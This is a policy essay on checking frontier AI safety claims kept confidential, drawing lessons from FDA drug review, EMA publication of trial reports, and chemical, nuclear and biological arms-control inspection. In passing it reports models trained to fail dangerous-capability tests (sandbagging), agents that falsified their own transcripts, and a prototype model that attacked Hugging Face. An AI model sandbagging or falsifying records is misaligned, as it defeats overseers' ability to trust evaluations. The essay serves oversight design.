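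| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Chance the model is safe after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 97% | 18% |
| 30% | 84% | 40% |
| 5% | 80% | 80% |

A test that catches 5% of dangerous models is worthless here, because it passes safe and dangerous models equally often. An outsider who can't learn the catch rate doesn't know which row applies. Someone who thought catch rates of 90% and 30% were equally likely would put the chance that a model is safe at about 90% after it passed, but that estimate would depend on a guess about the test's catch rate.

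The numbers are invented, and a real outsider would also be unsure about the other two inputs. The share of safe models that pass matters less, however. If it were 80% instead of 95%, the chance that a model that passed is safe would still be about 97% with the better test and about 82% with the worse one.

### Should the tests be secret?

The most obvious argument for classifying a test is that it could guide attackers. A good hacking test may include unfixed flaws in real software, and the answer key to a test of nuclear weapons knowledge would partly explain how to build a weapon. Even the choice of questions can reveal what the government knows about making one.

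A second argument for secrecy is that developers would train their models on a published test. Such training raises the score on most benchmarks, but a developer would want a low score on a test of dangerous ability. The developer could train the model to fail the published questions without removing the underlying skill, which would make the model look safer than it was.

Both arguments are sound for test questions and answers, but the second doesn't require classification, since a tester can keep the questions private. NIST did something similar with an evaluation platform it launched in July, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Testers can also use technical methods to hide their questions from the developer whose model answers them. Neither argument is a reason to keep the public from knowing which version of a model the government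 tested, how long the test took or whether the model passed.

Critics of the classified framework object that outsiders can't detect mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The Next Web calls the result a de facto gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. Customers also can't tell whether the government is holding competing developers to the same standard.

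The government could solve part of this problem by publishing error rates without test questions, as Anthropic and the NNSA did for the nuclear classifier. Testers could measure the catch rate on capable models trained to hide the dangerous skill, like those in the UK institute's sandbagging experiment. If the test caught nine of ten such models, its true catch rate would probably be between 55% and nearly 100%. In the example above, a model that passed would then be at least about 90% likely to be safe.

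If officials worry that publishing a low catch rate would show a dishonest developer that the test is easy to beat, they could publish a minimum instead. If they stated that the test catches at least 80% of dangerous models, people could infer that a model that passes has at least a 95% chance of being safe, and the statement would give very little help to anyone trying to cheat. Officials who couldn't truthfully state such a minimum shouldn't use a pass to reassure people.

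The UK institute's researchers warned, though, that models trained to hide a skill may be easier to catch than ones that underperform for other reasons. Outsiders would also have to trust the published rate, which is another government claim about secret evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' article proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department sponsors such centers and includes the NSA. The Government Accountability Office, whose auditors report to Congress and can hold clearances, would be more independent of the NSA, but it would have to find people who know how to test a frontier model.

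## Confidential inspection in the drug industry

Since 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used confidential evidence to check companies' claims about new drugs before deciding whether they may sell them. It sees far more of the evidence than the public does, and for most of its history it disclosed almost nothing about the drugs it rejected. Its record and that of its European counterpart are a good test of whether confidential inspection can replace public checking.

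### How the FDA checks a claim

Since 1962, US law has required the maker of a new drug to show that it works as well as that it is safe. The FDA doesn't have to prove the drug harmful. If the evidence leaves serious doubt, the company can't sell it. A check runs roughly as follows:

1. Before testing the drug in people, the company sends the FDA its plan and its laboratory and animal data. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial.
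2. After the trials, the company submits full reports and data on each patient. The FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis instead of relying on the company's summary.
3. Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials, and compare the original records with the application.
4. The FDA approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the problems that prevent approval.

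The inspectors' powers come from 21 U.S.C. § 374. According to the text on govinfo, a drug factory inspection extends to "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" that bear on a possible violation. It does not extend to financial data, pricing data or most research data, but it does cover the data on new drugs that companies have to report. In December 2022, Congress specified that inspectors may also enter trial sites, copy study records and use the electronic systems that hold them.

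Section 331, also on govinfo, makes it an offense for a company to refuse entry, or for anyone to reveal a trade secret "method or process" learned through an inspection or an application. The exceptions are disclosures within the department, to a court in a case under the act, or to Congress. The ban on disclosure covers things like the recipe for an active ingredient. It doesn't mention trial results, which the FDA has kept confidential under other rules, some of which it wrote itself.

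Drug companies accept confidential inspection because they can't sell their drugs without it. But they opposed similar visits by biological weapons inspectors, whose approval they didn't need.

The FDA sees only a sample of the original records. The inspector general of its parent department estimated in 2007 that the agency had visited about 1% of trial sites over several years. Inspectors' findings also don't always reach the people who need them. In 2015, Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious violations, including falsified data. Only 3 of the 78 journal articles about those trials mentioned the violations.

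For some medical devices, the manufacturer can choose a private inspector from a list of organizations the FDA has accredited. This arrangement resembles the Illinois audit law for AI developers, but its terms are stricter. The inspecting organization may have no financial or consulting ties to any company that makes or sells products the FDA regulates. It must keep what it learns confidential, except that it may show everything to the FDA, which audits its work. Illinois officials, by contrast, are entitled only to a redacted audit report. A device inspector who knowingly leaves a material fact out of a report commits an offense.

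### A supplier's secret file

Many drug makers buy an active ingredient from a supplier that doesn't want its customers to know how it makes the ingredient. The FDA handles this with a drug master file. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, lets other companies rely on the file "without the holder having to disclose the information" to them.

Suppose a supplier has a secret process for making the ingredient in a blood pressure pill. It describes the process in a master file, sends the file to the FDA, and signs a letter authorizing the FDA to consult the file when reviewing the pill maker's application. FDA reviewers read the file only after the pill maker attaches a copy of the letter to its application. According to FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), if the reviewers find a flaw, they give the supplier the details but tell the pill maker only the general subject and that the FDA needs more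 information.

The pill maker can therefore lose months over a problem it isn't allowed to see. A badly written letter can cause the same delay. *Letters of Authorization*, an FDA presentation (Johnson, 2026), gives the example of a supplier with two factories, one of which the FDA has never inspected. The drug maker buys only from the other. But the FDA assumes an application relies on everything in the master file, so it rejects the drug because of the uninspected factory. The supplier fixes this with a new letter that names the factory the drug maker uses.

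An AI developer could file its training records with a regulator in the same way, and a company building medical software on the model could rely on them without reading them. The rule on changes would also help, because a supplier must notify every authorized customer in writing when it changes its file. But the FDA never approves or rejects a master file separately. It reads one only when somebody seeks permission to sell a drug that relies on it, so a regulator following the same rule would not read an AI developer's records unless a product that relied on them needed approval.

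### Fabricated studies at Industrial Bio-Test

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories did more than a third of the toxicology testing in the United States. Drug and chemical companies submitted its animal studies to federal agencies, whose reviewers read the reports but rarely visited the laboratory.

In 1976, an FDA pathologist grew suspicious of a rat study and visited the laboratory that had run it. Investigators found that staff had replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it, and had invented results for tests they never ran. The FDA audited 867 of the laboratory's studies and found 618, or 71%, invalid. A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

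Publishing the reports probably wouldn't have exposed this, because outside scientists would have read the same invented results as the FDA's reviewers. The agency needed to compare the reports with the raw records. Its good laboratory practice rules, in force since 1979, make that possible. Each study must have a written plan, a named director, and a quality assurance unit that monitors the study and is separate from the people running it. The laboratory must keep the raw data and specimens, and if it refuses an inspection, the FDA won't consider the study.

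Evaluators of AI models often have a developer's final score but not the discarded runs, which puts them in a position similar to the FDA's before 1976. The laboratory rules were written to allow comparisons like METR's test of whether the Hugging Face transcripts were complete.

### Tamiflu

The dispute over Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche, was about how to interpret real data. Governments bought large stockpiles in case of a pandemic, with Britain alone spending £424 million. They did so partly because a 2003 analysis of ten company trials found that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions. Eight of those trials had never appeared in full in a journal.

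Regulators had access to confidential evidence about Tamiflu and still disagreed. The American label said nobody had shown that the drug prevented serious bacterial complications. According to the European label, it reduced the share of patients with certain chest complications from 12.7% to 8.6%. A doctor who read both labels could not tell which was right.

In 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, a network of researchers who assess medical evidence, asked Roche for the full reports of its Tamiflu trials. Roche offered some material under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers declined to sign. They got the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign. Their 2014 review of 20 trials found that Tamiflu shortened adults' flu symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It also caused nausea and vomiting and had no clear effect on hospital admissions.

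Other researchers, funded by Roche through a foundation, then analyzed data on individual patients. They found that among people who actually had flu, symptoms ended about 25 hours sooner with the drug and hospital admissions fell from 1.7% to 0.6%. A 2023 review of 15 trials again found no clear effect on hospital admissions.

Researchers still disagreed after getting full access, partly because some count everyone who took the drug while others count only those with confirmed flu. Hospital admissions were also so rare that a handful of cases makes a big difference. But doctors and governments can now see why the experts disagree. If a single regulator had read the reports in private and announced a verdict, doctors and governments would have learned only that regulator's conclusion.

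### Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents. A 2001 journal article about the trial called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective," as Doshi (2015) recounts. In 2015, independent researchers reanalyzed the trial using tens of thousands of pages of the company's documents and reached the opposite conclusion.

In their report, *Restoring Study 329*, scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on an older drug and 9.1 on a placebo, differences that chance could easily explain (P = 0.20). Patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behavior. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* adds that the researchers saw the original case forms for 34% of the 275 participants, which let them identify suicidal events that the company had filed under milder labels such as "mood lability."

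The benefit reported in the first article came from measures that were not in the trial's plan. The plan named eight measures of success, and paroxetine beat the placebo on none of them. The company looked at 27 measures in all, and four favored the drug. If 27 measures were independent and the drug did nothing, there would still be about a 75% chance of at least one false success at the usual 5% level. The real measures overlapped, so that figure is only a rough guide, but this risk is why regulators want companies to name their measures in advance.

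An FDA reviewer had already correctly judged Study 329 a failed trial in 2002, but in private. The agency never approved Paxil for anyone under 18. But American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, and many relied on the published article. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. The company settled and agreed to post summaries of its trials.

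The article is still in the journal. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached a warning to it shortly after a critic sued to have it retracted. A judge dismissed the lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

Of these cases, Study 329 is the most worrying for confidential AI evaluations. Even when a government tester evaluates a model correctly, people will rely on the developer's account if it is the only one they can read.

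### Europe publishes the trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, began releasing trial reports on request in 2010. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it also publishes the clinical reports behind its decisions without waiting for a request, including reports on drugs it turned down. A company can propose redactions but must justify each one, and the agency decides which to accept. Data on individual patients stay private.

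The policy depended heavily on staff. EMA posted the first reports in October 2016, then suspended most publication at the end of 2018 as it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. In September 2023, it restarted publication with drugs that contain new active substances, and planned to add other applications in stages.

Two companies sued the agency over its release of reports on request. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a trial report on a muscular dystrophy drug, and MSD wanted to withhold toxicology reports on a flea treatment for pets. Both argued that the law should presume such reports to be entirely confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against both on January 22, 2020, although its own adviser had recommended the opposite result. The court held that a company must identify the passages it wants to protect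 and explain how releasing them would harm it, and that the risk of harm must be foreseeable, not hypothetical. In the American case on Monsanto's pesticide data, much depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data.

The regulation behind these rulings also covers documents that AI developers give the European Commission, but the outcome could differ. The court has accepted a general presumption of confidentiality for some kinds of file, such as those in competition cases, and the Commission could argue that this presumption should also cover files from an investigation of a model.

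### The FDA's rejection letters

Under an FDA regulation reproduced by GPO (2013), the agency normally doesn't disclose that an application exists until it approves the drug. Companies whose drugs it rejected could therefore choose how much to tell the public, within the limits of securities law.

Drug companies told the public very little about why the FDA rejected their applications. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. The releases gave 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers refusals at an earlier stage, when the FDA won't accept an application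 for review. Companies disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. That September, it added 89 more, all about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to release future letters promptly. It stopped releasing letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a petition against the practice. PharmExec's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL’s Following Citizen’s Petition* (2026) reports that the company wanted notice before publication and ten days to contest it, and also argued that the practice was unlawful.

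The request for notice is reasonable, and companies in Europe already get a chance to defend their redactions. The legal objection is fairly strong. In RAPS's *Expert*, a report by a society of regulatory professionals, the lawyer Eva Temkin argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations. The agency seems to have recognized the problem. According to Fierce Biotech (2026), it has sought to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and its commissioner asked Congress for explicit permission to release the letters' contents.

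The FDA resumed publishing complete response letters on July 10. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters in the batch, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) reported 16. On October 2, the agency was still promoting the policy in a plan for greater openness, but by November 12 it seemed to have stopped publishing the letters again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

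A shortage of staff may be as big an obstacle to publication as the law. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, considered publishing the letters but decided against it because redacting them would take too many people. Officials who want to publish AI evaluations will need staff to redact them as well as staff to run them.

### Is a frontier model enough like a drug?

Confidential inspection works for drugs partly because the product stays the same. A pill approved this year should contain the same ingredients in ten years, and the manufacturer needs permission for changes that could significantly affect it. An AI developer can also freeze a model's weights, and a checker can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed. But developers also change the filters, instructions and tools around the weights, so it is harder to establish that the whole product is the same.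 Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks." They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. The FDA already has a related arrangement for medical devices that contain AI, which lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its application and make them later without submitting a new one.

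The pace of AI development makes this worse. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and a frontier developer would probably release two or three newer models in that time.

The FDA also has leverage because a company earns nothing from a drug until the agency approves it. No American law requires a frontier developer to prove its model safe before release. The European Commission can demand evidence and restrict sales, but it has to open a case, while the FDA can wait for the company to send better data. A legislature could let an AI regulator block sales of a model until it approves the model. That approval would still come too late for a model like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to sell. The FDA's power to stop a trial before the first patient takes the drug is a closer parallel.

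Above all, frontier AI lacks standard methods. A drug trial usually has a control group, measures named in advance and an agreed statistical test, so a reviewer can recognize a bad one. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside AI assessments as "nascent." METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, and METR had no rule for choosing which figure to use. When methods are this unsettled, a regulator's private verdict provides less assurance, and outsiders have more reason to want to see how the regulator reached it.

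Safety evidence is harder to separate from sensitive information in AI than in the drug industry. In a drug application, the secret that competitors want most is usually how to make the drug, while the evidence of safety is in the trial results. EMA can therefore publish the results and still keep the manufacturing process secret. With AI, the transcripts and methods behind a safety test can themselves be dangerous to release or useful to a rival.

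Researchers disagree about how much of the FDA's system to copy for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, recommended in 2023 that governments require approval for the most capable models, give regulators direct access to the evidence and put the burden of proof on developers. In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that a simple version of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies are involved in building and using a model. Brundage and colleagues draw on a wider range of industries and propose that private auditors be supervised by a body modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

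Carpenter and Ezell have the better argument about approval, at least until testers agree on what a safe result looks like. But the laboratory rules that followed Industrial Bio-Test don't depend on that agreement. A regulator could require developers to write down a test plan in advance, keep records of every run, including failures, and let an inspector compare the records with the published score. If a developer refused, the regulator could disregard the score, as the FDA does with a study from a laboratory that refuses inspection.

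## Managed inspection in arms control

A drug company that turns away an FDA inspector risks losing its right to sell the drug. Nobody has that kind of power over a nuclear-armed government, and no such government will show a rival the inside of a warhead. Rival states have still found ways to check each other's promises. One of the most important is managed access, which lets the inspected side hide sensitive things if it satisfies the inspectors in some other way.

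### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects plants that members declare. A member that suspects another of cheating at other sites can demand a challenge inspection. The convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets it name any place in the other country, and the accused government has no right to refuse.

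The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out most of the procedure:

1. **Request.** The accusing state tells the OPCW what it suspects and why, and marks the site's boundary on a map. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes three-quarters of its members. Neither of the two states involved can vote.
2. **Notice.** The OPCW warns the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
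3. **Perimeter.** The accused state may propose a different boundary, but it has to enclose the whole area in the request. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the accused state's boundary stands.
4. **Exits.** Within 12 hours of the landing, the accused state must start recording every vehicle that leaves. The inspectors take over when they arrive, and may also sample air and soil around the edge of the site.
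5. **Entry.** The inspectors get inside no later than 108 hours after landing. They have 84 hours for the inspection unless the state agrees to more.

A state that used all the time allowed could keep inspectors out for five days after the shortest permitted warning, and nobody would have to record exits from the site for the first 24 hours. Inspectors also can't search people or private cars leaving the site. These limits are tolerable for chemical weapons because a production line is hard to move and leaves residues behind.

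The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate access to each place within the site. The inspected state may remove papers from offices, put covers over equipment and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, to keep a company's recipe secret. It may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors see only some of the buildings but choose which ones.

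Random selection is better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose a site has 40 buildings and inspectors may visit 10 chosen at random. If the state is hiding weapons work in one building, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If the work takes up four buildings, their chance of choosing at least one rises to about 70%.

Whenever a state gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion by other means. It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty also forbids a state from using its right to protect secrets in order to hide a violation.

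The final report must cover how much access the inspectors got and whether it was enough to do their job. The inspected state can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of the report, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to do so. Every member state receives the resulting report. These terms are considerably better than those METR had with OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR couldn't run the deactivated model behind most of the attack and had no right to demand an alternative, and OpenAI made the final decision on redactions.

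### The rules for inspectors

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, sets out the inspectors' duties. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and may not record anything they happen to notice that has nothing to do with the treaty. People within the OPCW see confidential material only if their work requires it. Some documents stay locked up at the inspected plant.

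All staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the annex separately forbids former staff from disclosing secrets, with no end date. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see its secrets. If someone leaks, the director-general must investigate, can discipline the person, and in serious cases can waive their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable process this way couldn't recover the loss from it.

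AI evaluators could adopt most of these rules without much difficulty, but the ban on recording unrelated information would need some thought because unexpected findings matter in AI evaluations. An inspector checking a chemical plant knows which substances to look for, whereas METR was studying something else when it discovered that agents had falsified their transcripts.

### A procedure nobody has used

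No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for special missions, for example in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Members have also accused others of violating the treaty without requesting a challenge inspection, as the United States did with Iran, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

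A state that suspects a violation has reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. It has to explain the basis for its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they cleared it. The request may also provoke a retaliatory one. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure this effect.

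Disuse also makes the procedure harder to carry out. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had no record of providing radio frequencies for them. A right to inspect AI developers could fall into disuse in the same way if each inspection required an official to make a public accusation.

### The IAEA can ask for itself

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared facilities, the agency's members agreed on stronger rules, the Additional Protocol. It was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. The IAEA's 1997 model text, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, calls visits under these rules "complementary access".

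| | Challenge inspection, chemical weapons | Complementary access, nuclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it | A state that suspects another | The IAEA |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 hours before entry | At least 24 hours, or about two if inspectors are already at the site |
| What the state may protect | National security and anything unrelated to chemical weapons | Information that could spread weapons, trade secrets, safety and security |
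| What protection can't do | Excuse the state from making every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion | Stop the IAEA from doing what it needs for "credible assurance" |
| Use | None by July 2025 | Regular |

Because the IAEA decides when to visit, no government has to accuse another, and a visit can be routine. In 2019 and 2020, the agency used complementary access at three places Iran had never declared and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran has signed the Additional Protocol but never brought it into force. It applied the rules voluntarily until 2021, which shows how much such access depends on consent.

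### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. In 1995, a group of its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, with managed access to protect secrets. By July 24, 2001, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had supported using the chairman's draft to finish the work, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft the next day.

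Commercial secrecy was a large part of the American case. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the negotiator argued that a visitor could learn some secrets even if equipment were covered. The size of a plant can show how large a company expects its market to be, and the layout of its equipment may be what makes it efficient. A company would have to conceal so much that it would look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit that suspicion.

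American drug companies had made similar arguments for years. Their trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine international visits to its members' plants, which FDA inspectors already visited. But an FDA inspector works for the company's own government and can be prosecuted for revealing a secret process, while an international team might include people from countries with competing industries.

But practice inspections had given reason for optimism. In the early 1990s, Britain ran trial inspections at biological sites, including pharmaceutical ones, and concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant. On August 1, 2001, a week after Mahley's speech, the OPCW announced that it had completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States under the chemical treaty.

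These trials took place at cooperative sites that had nothing to hide, so they are better evidence that inspections can protect secrets than that they can detect violations. Mahley's more serious argument was about detection. Thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to biological weapons, and much of their equipment is the same whether they make vaccines or weapons. The United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even those wouldn't produce useful, accurate or complete information.

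If that is right, the protocol would have put some secrets at risk for very little evidence. But its supporters didn't need inspections to be perfect, because a violator who has to declare sites, answer questions and prepare for visitors has more chances to make a mistake. James Leonard, a former US ambassador who testified alongside Mahley that July, told Congress that American security would be "enhanced by the completion of the protocol," according to the introduction to Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

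The drug industry's exact influence is hard to establish, because the government also wanted to protect its biodefense work. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that a State Department official said the review found 37 problems with the draft. They also quote Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House and wrote that the previous administration would have "embraced" the protocol. After the United States announced its rejection, the negotiators couldn't even agree on a report about their work.

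### Devices that answer only yes or no

A cover cannot protect a secret that is in the thing inspectors have to measure. To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, inspectors want to detect the radiation from the plutonium inside. But a detailed measurement can reveal how the warhead works, and nuclear-armed states have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries build nuclear weapons.

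An information barrier is meant to solve this. It is a sealed instrument that takes the detailed measurement, compares it with agreed limits and lights a green or red lamp. The inspectors see only the lamp, not the data. For example, the lamp might turn green if the object contains weapons-grade plutonium.

Both sides have to trust the measuring device. The host fears that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspectors fear that it gives a passing result whatever it measures. Neither side will accept a device that the other built alone or kept overnight, and the host won't let the inspectors take the device home to examine after it has measured a warhead.

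One remedy is to build many copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the host has rigged five of ten copies. If the inspectors use one and dismantle another, there is a 28% chance that they use a rigged copy and find nothing wrong with the one they dismantle. If they dismantle three others, the chance falls to 6%. Random selection protects the inspectors only if they can recognize a rigged copy when they open it, which is much harder with a modern computer chip than with a simple circuit.

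Britain and Norway began working together on these problems in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the project also tested whether such a country could help check disarmament. The two countries built an information barrier, and in June 2009 they rehearsed dismantling a warhead in Norway. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and the British played the inspectors. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Britain hosted another exercise on managed access the following year, with Norwegians as the inspectors.

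The exercises showed that the two countries could agree on a device and a procedure without sharing warhead secrets. They were a much weaker test of whether this would work between countries that mistrust each other, since the two are allies and everyone knew about the cobalt. A real inspector would also want proof that the first object in the chain was a genuine warhead.

### Proving a match without showing the contents

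In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues explained their version with marbles.

A host has two cups and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles, *x*, without revealing *x*. The host secretly puts 100 − *x* marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector then decides which cup goes into which bucket, and the host pours. If the host is honest, the inspector counts (100 − *x*) + *x* = 100 marbles in each bucket whatever *x* is, so the count reveals nothing about *x*.

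Now suppose the cups contain 30 and 20 marbles. The host's best option is to put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other.

| The inspector's choice | First bucket | Second bucket | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup of 30 into the bucket of 70, cup of 20 into the bucket of 80 | 100 | 100 | The host gets away with it |
| Cup of 20 into the bucket of 70, cup of 30 into the bucket of 80 | 90 | 110 | The inspector catches the host |

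A cheating host can't know the choice in advance, so they have a 50% chance of getting caught each round. Repeating the game with freshly prepared buckets reduces their chance of escaping every time to 1 in 32, or about 3%, after five rounds and to below 0.1% after ten.

Inspectors can check a warhead by comparing it with a trusted reference warhead. The host fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors, which record hits as bubbles in a gel. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the number of bubbles that should bring all the detectors to the same total. If the objects match, every detector shows about that total, so the picture is blank.

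Random variation could still reveal something about *x*, because neutron counts fluctuate by an amount that depends on their average. The host therefore draws the preloaded numbers from a Poisson distribution, which neutron counts also follow. The sum of two independent Poisson counts with averages of 1,000 − *x* and *x* is a Poisson count with an average of 1,000, so neither the average total nor its noise depends on *x*.

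Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea with real neutrons in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). The objects were arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes. The detectors could confirm that two objects were the same without revealing their shape or composition, and they showed a difference when the arrangement changed. Because the detectors had no electronics, neither side had to worry about hidden software.

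A few cubes are much simpler than a warhead, and high-energy neutrons don't distinguish well between plutonium isotopes. In 2018, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian demonstrated a different method, based on gamma rays, that can detect a change of isotope. The neutron proposal also protects only a host who is honest and careful. In the marble example, a bad match shows the inspector a difference of ten, so a host who accidentally misloaded the detectors could reveal part of a design. A match proves only that two objects are alike, so the inspectors still need a genuine warhead for reference, perhaps one they have picked at random from a deployed missile.

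### Six ways to check large AI projects

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on AI without exposing models, data or code. For instance, a rule might require a new frontier model to pass certain weapons-related tests before its owner deploys it widely. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and assumes that a government may be determined to cheat.

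Baker and colleagues divide the verification problem into declared and undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the model came from the training run its owner describes and that it has the properties the rule requires. For undeclared work, they have to account for all the computing at known data centers and make sure there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own, so that if one fails, another can replace it.

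| Layer | What it has to observe | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | Records that each chip makes of its own work | Some versions are common, but unsolved problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, plus reruns of declared work | Could fit existing chips, but important technical problems are unsolved |
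| Whistleblower programs | What staff know and are willing to report in confidence | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Has precedents and is fairly simple |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use for other purposes; other countries can't easily check the results |

In the sensor layer, a developer declares its training run and saves the model at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training in those intervals on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same result. If a developer falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals and the inspectors repeated 100, they would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one falsified interval.

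Inspectors also have to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The IAEA does a similar check on nuclear material. It compares the amount recorded in a plant's books with the amount measured there, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for." In an AI data center, a power meter would help show how much computing the chips could have done.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, does about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the sensors could be wrong by 5%, the owner could hide about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly five times what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so it knows roughly how precise its measurements have to be. There is no agreed equivalent for computing, and the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling as methods improve.

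Baker and colleagues describe a plausible solution to every problem they identify, but they expect that, without much more research, a government could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers. The three layers that depend on people are available sooner. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is responsible.

I would be cautious about counting the layers as six separate chances.

 

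If six verification methods each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it about 98% of the time. But a frightened workforce could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews, and a flaw in the trusted cluster could affect both the taps and the sensors.

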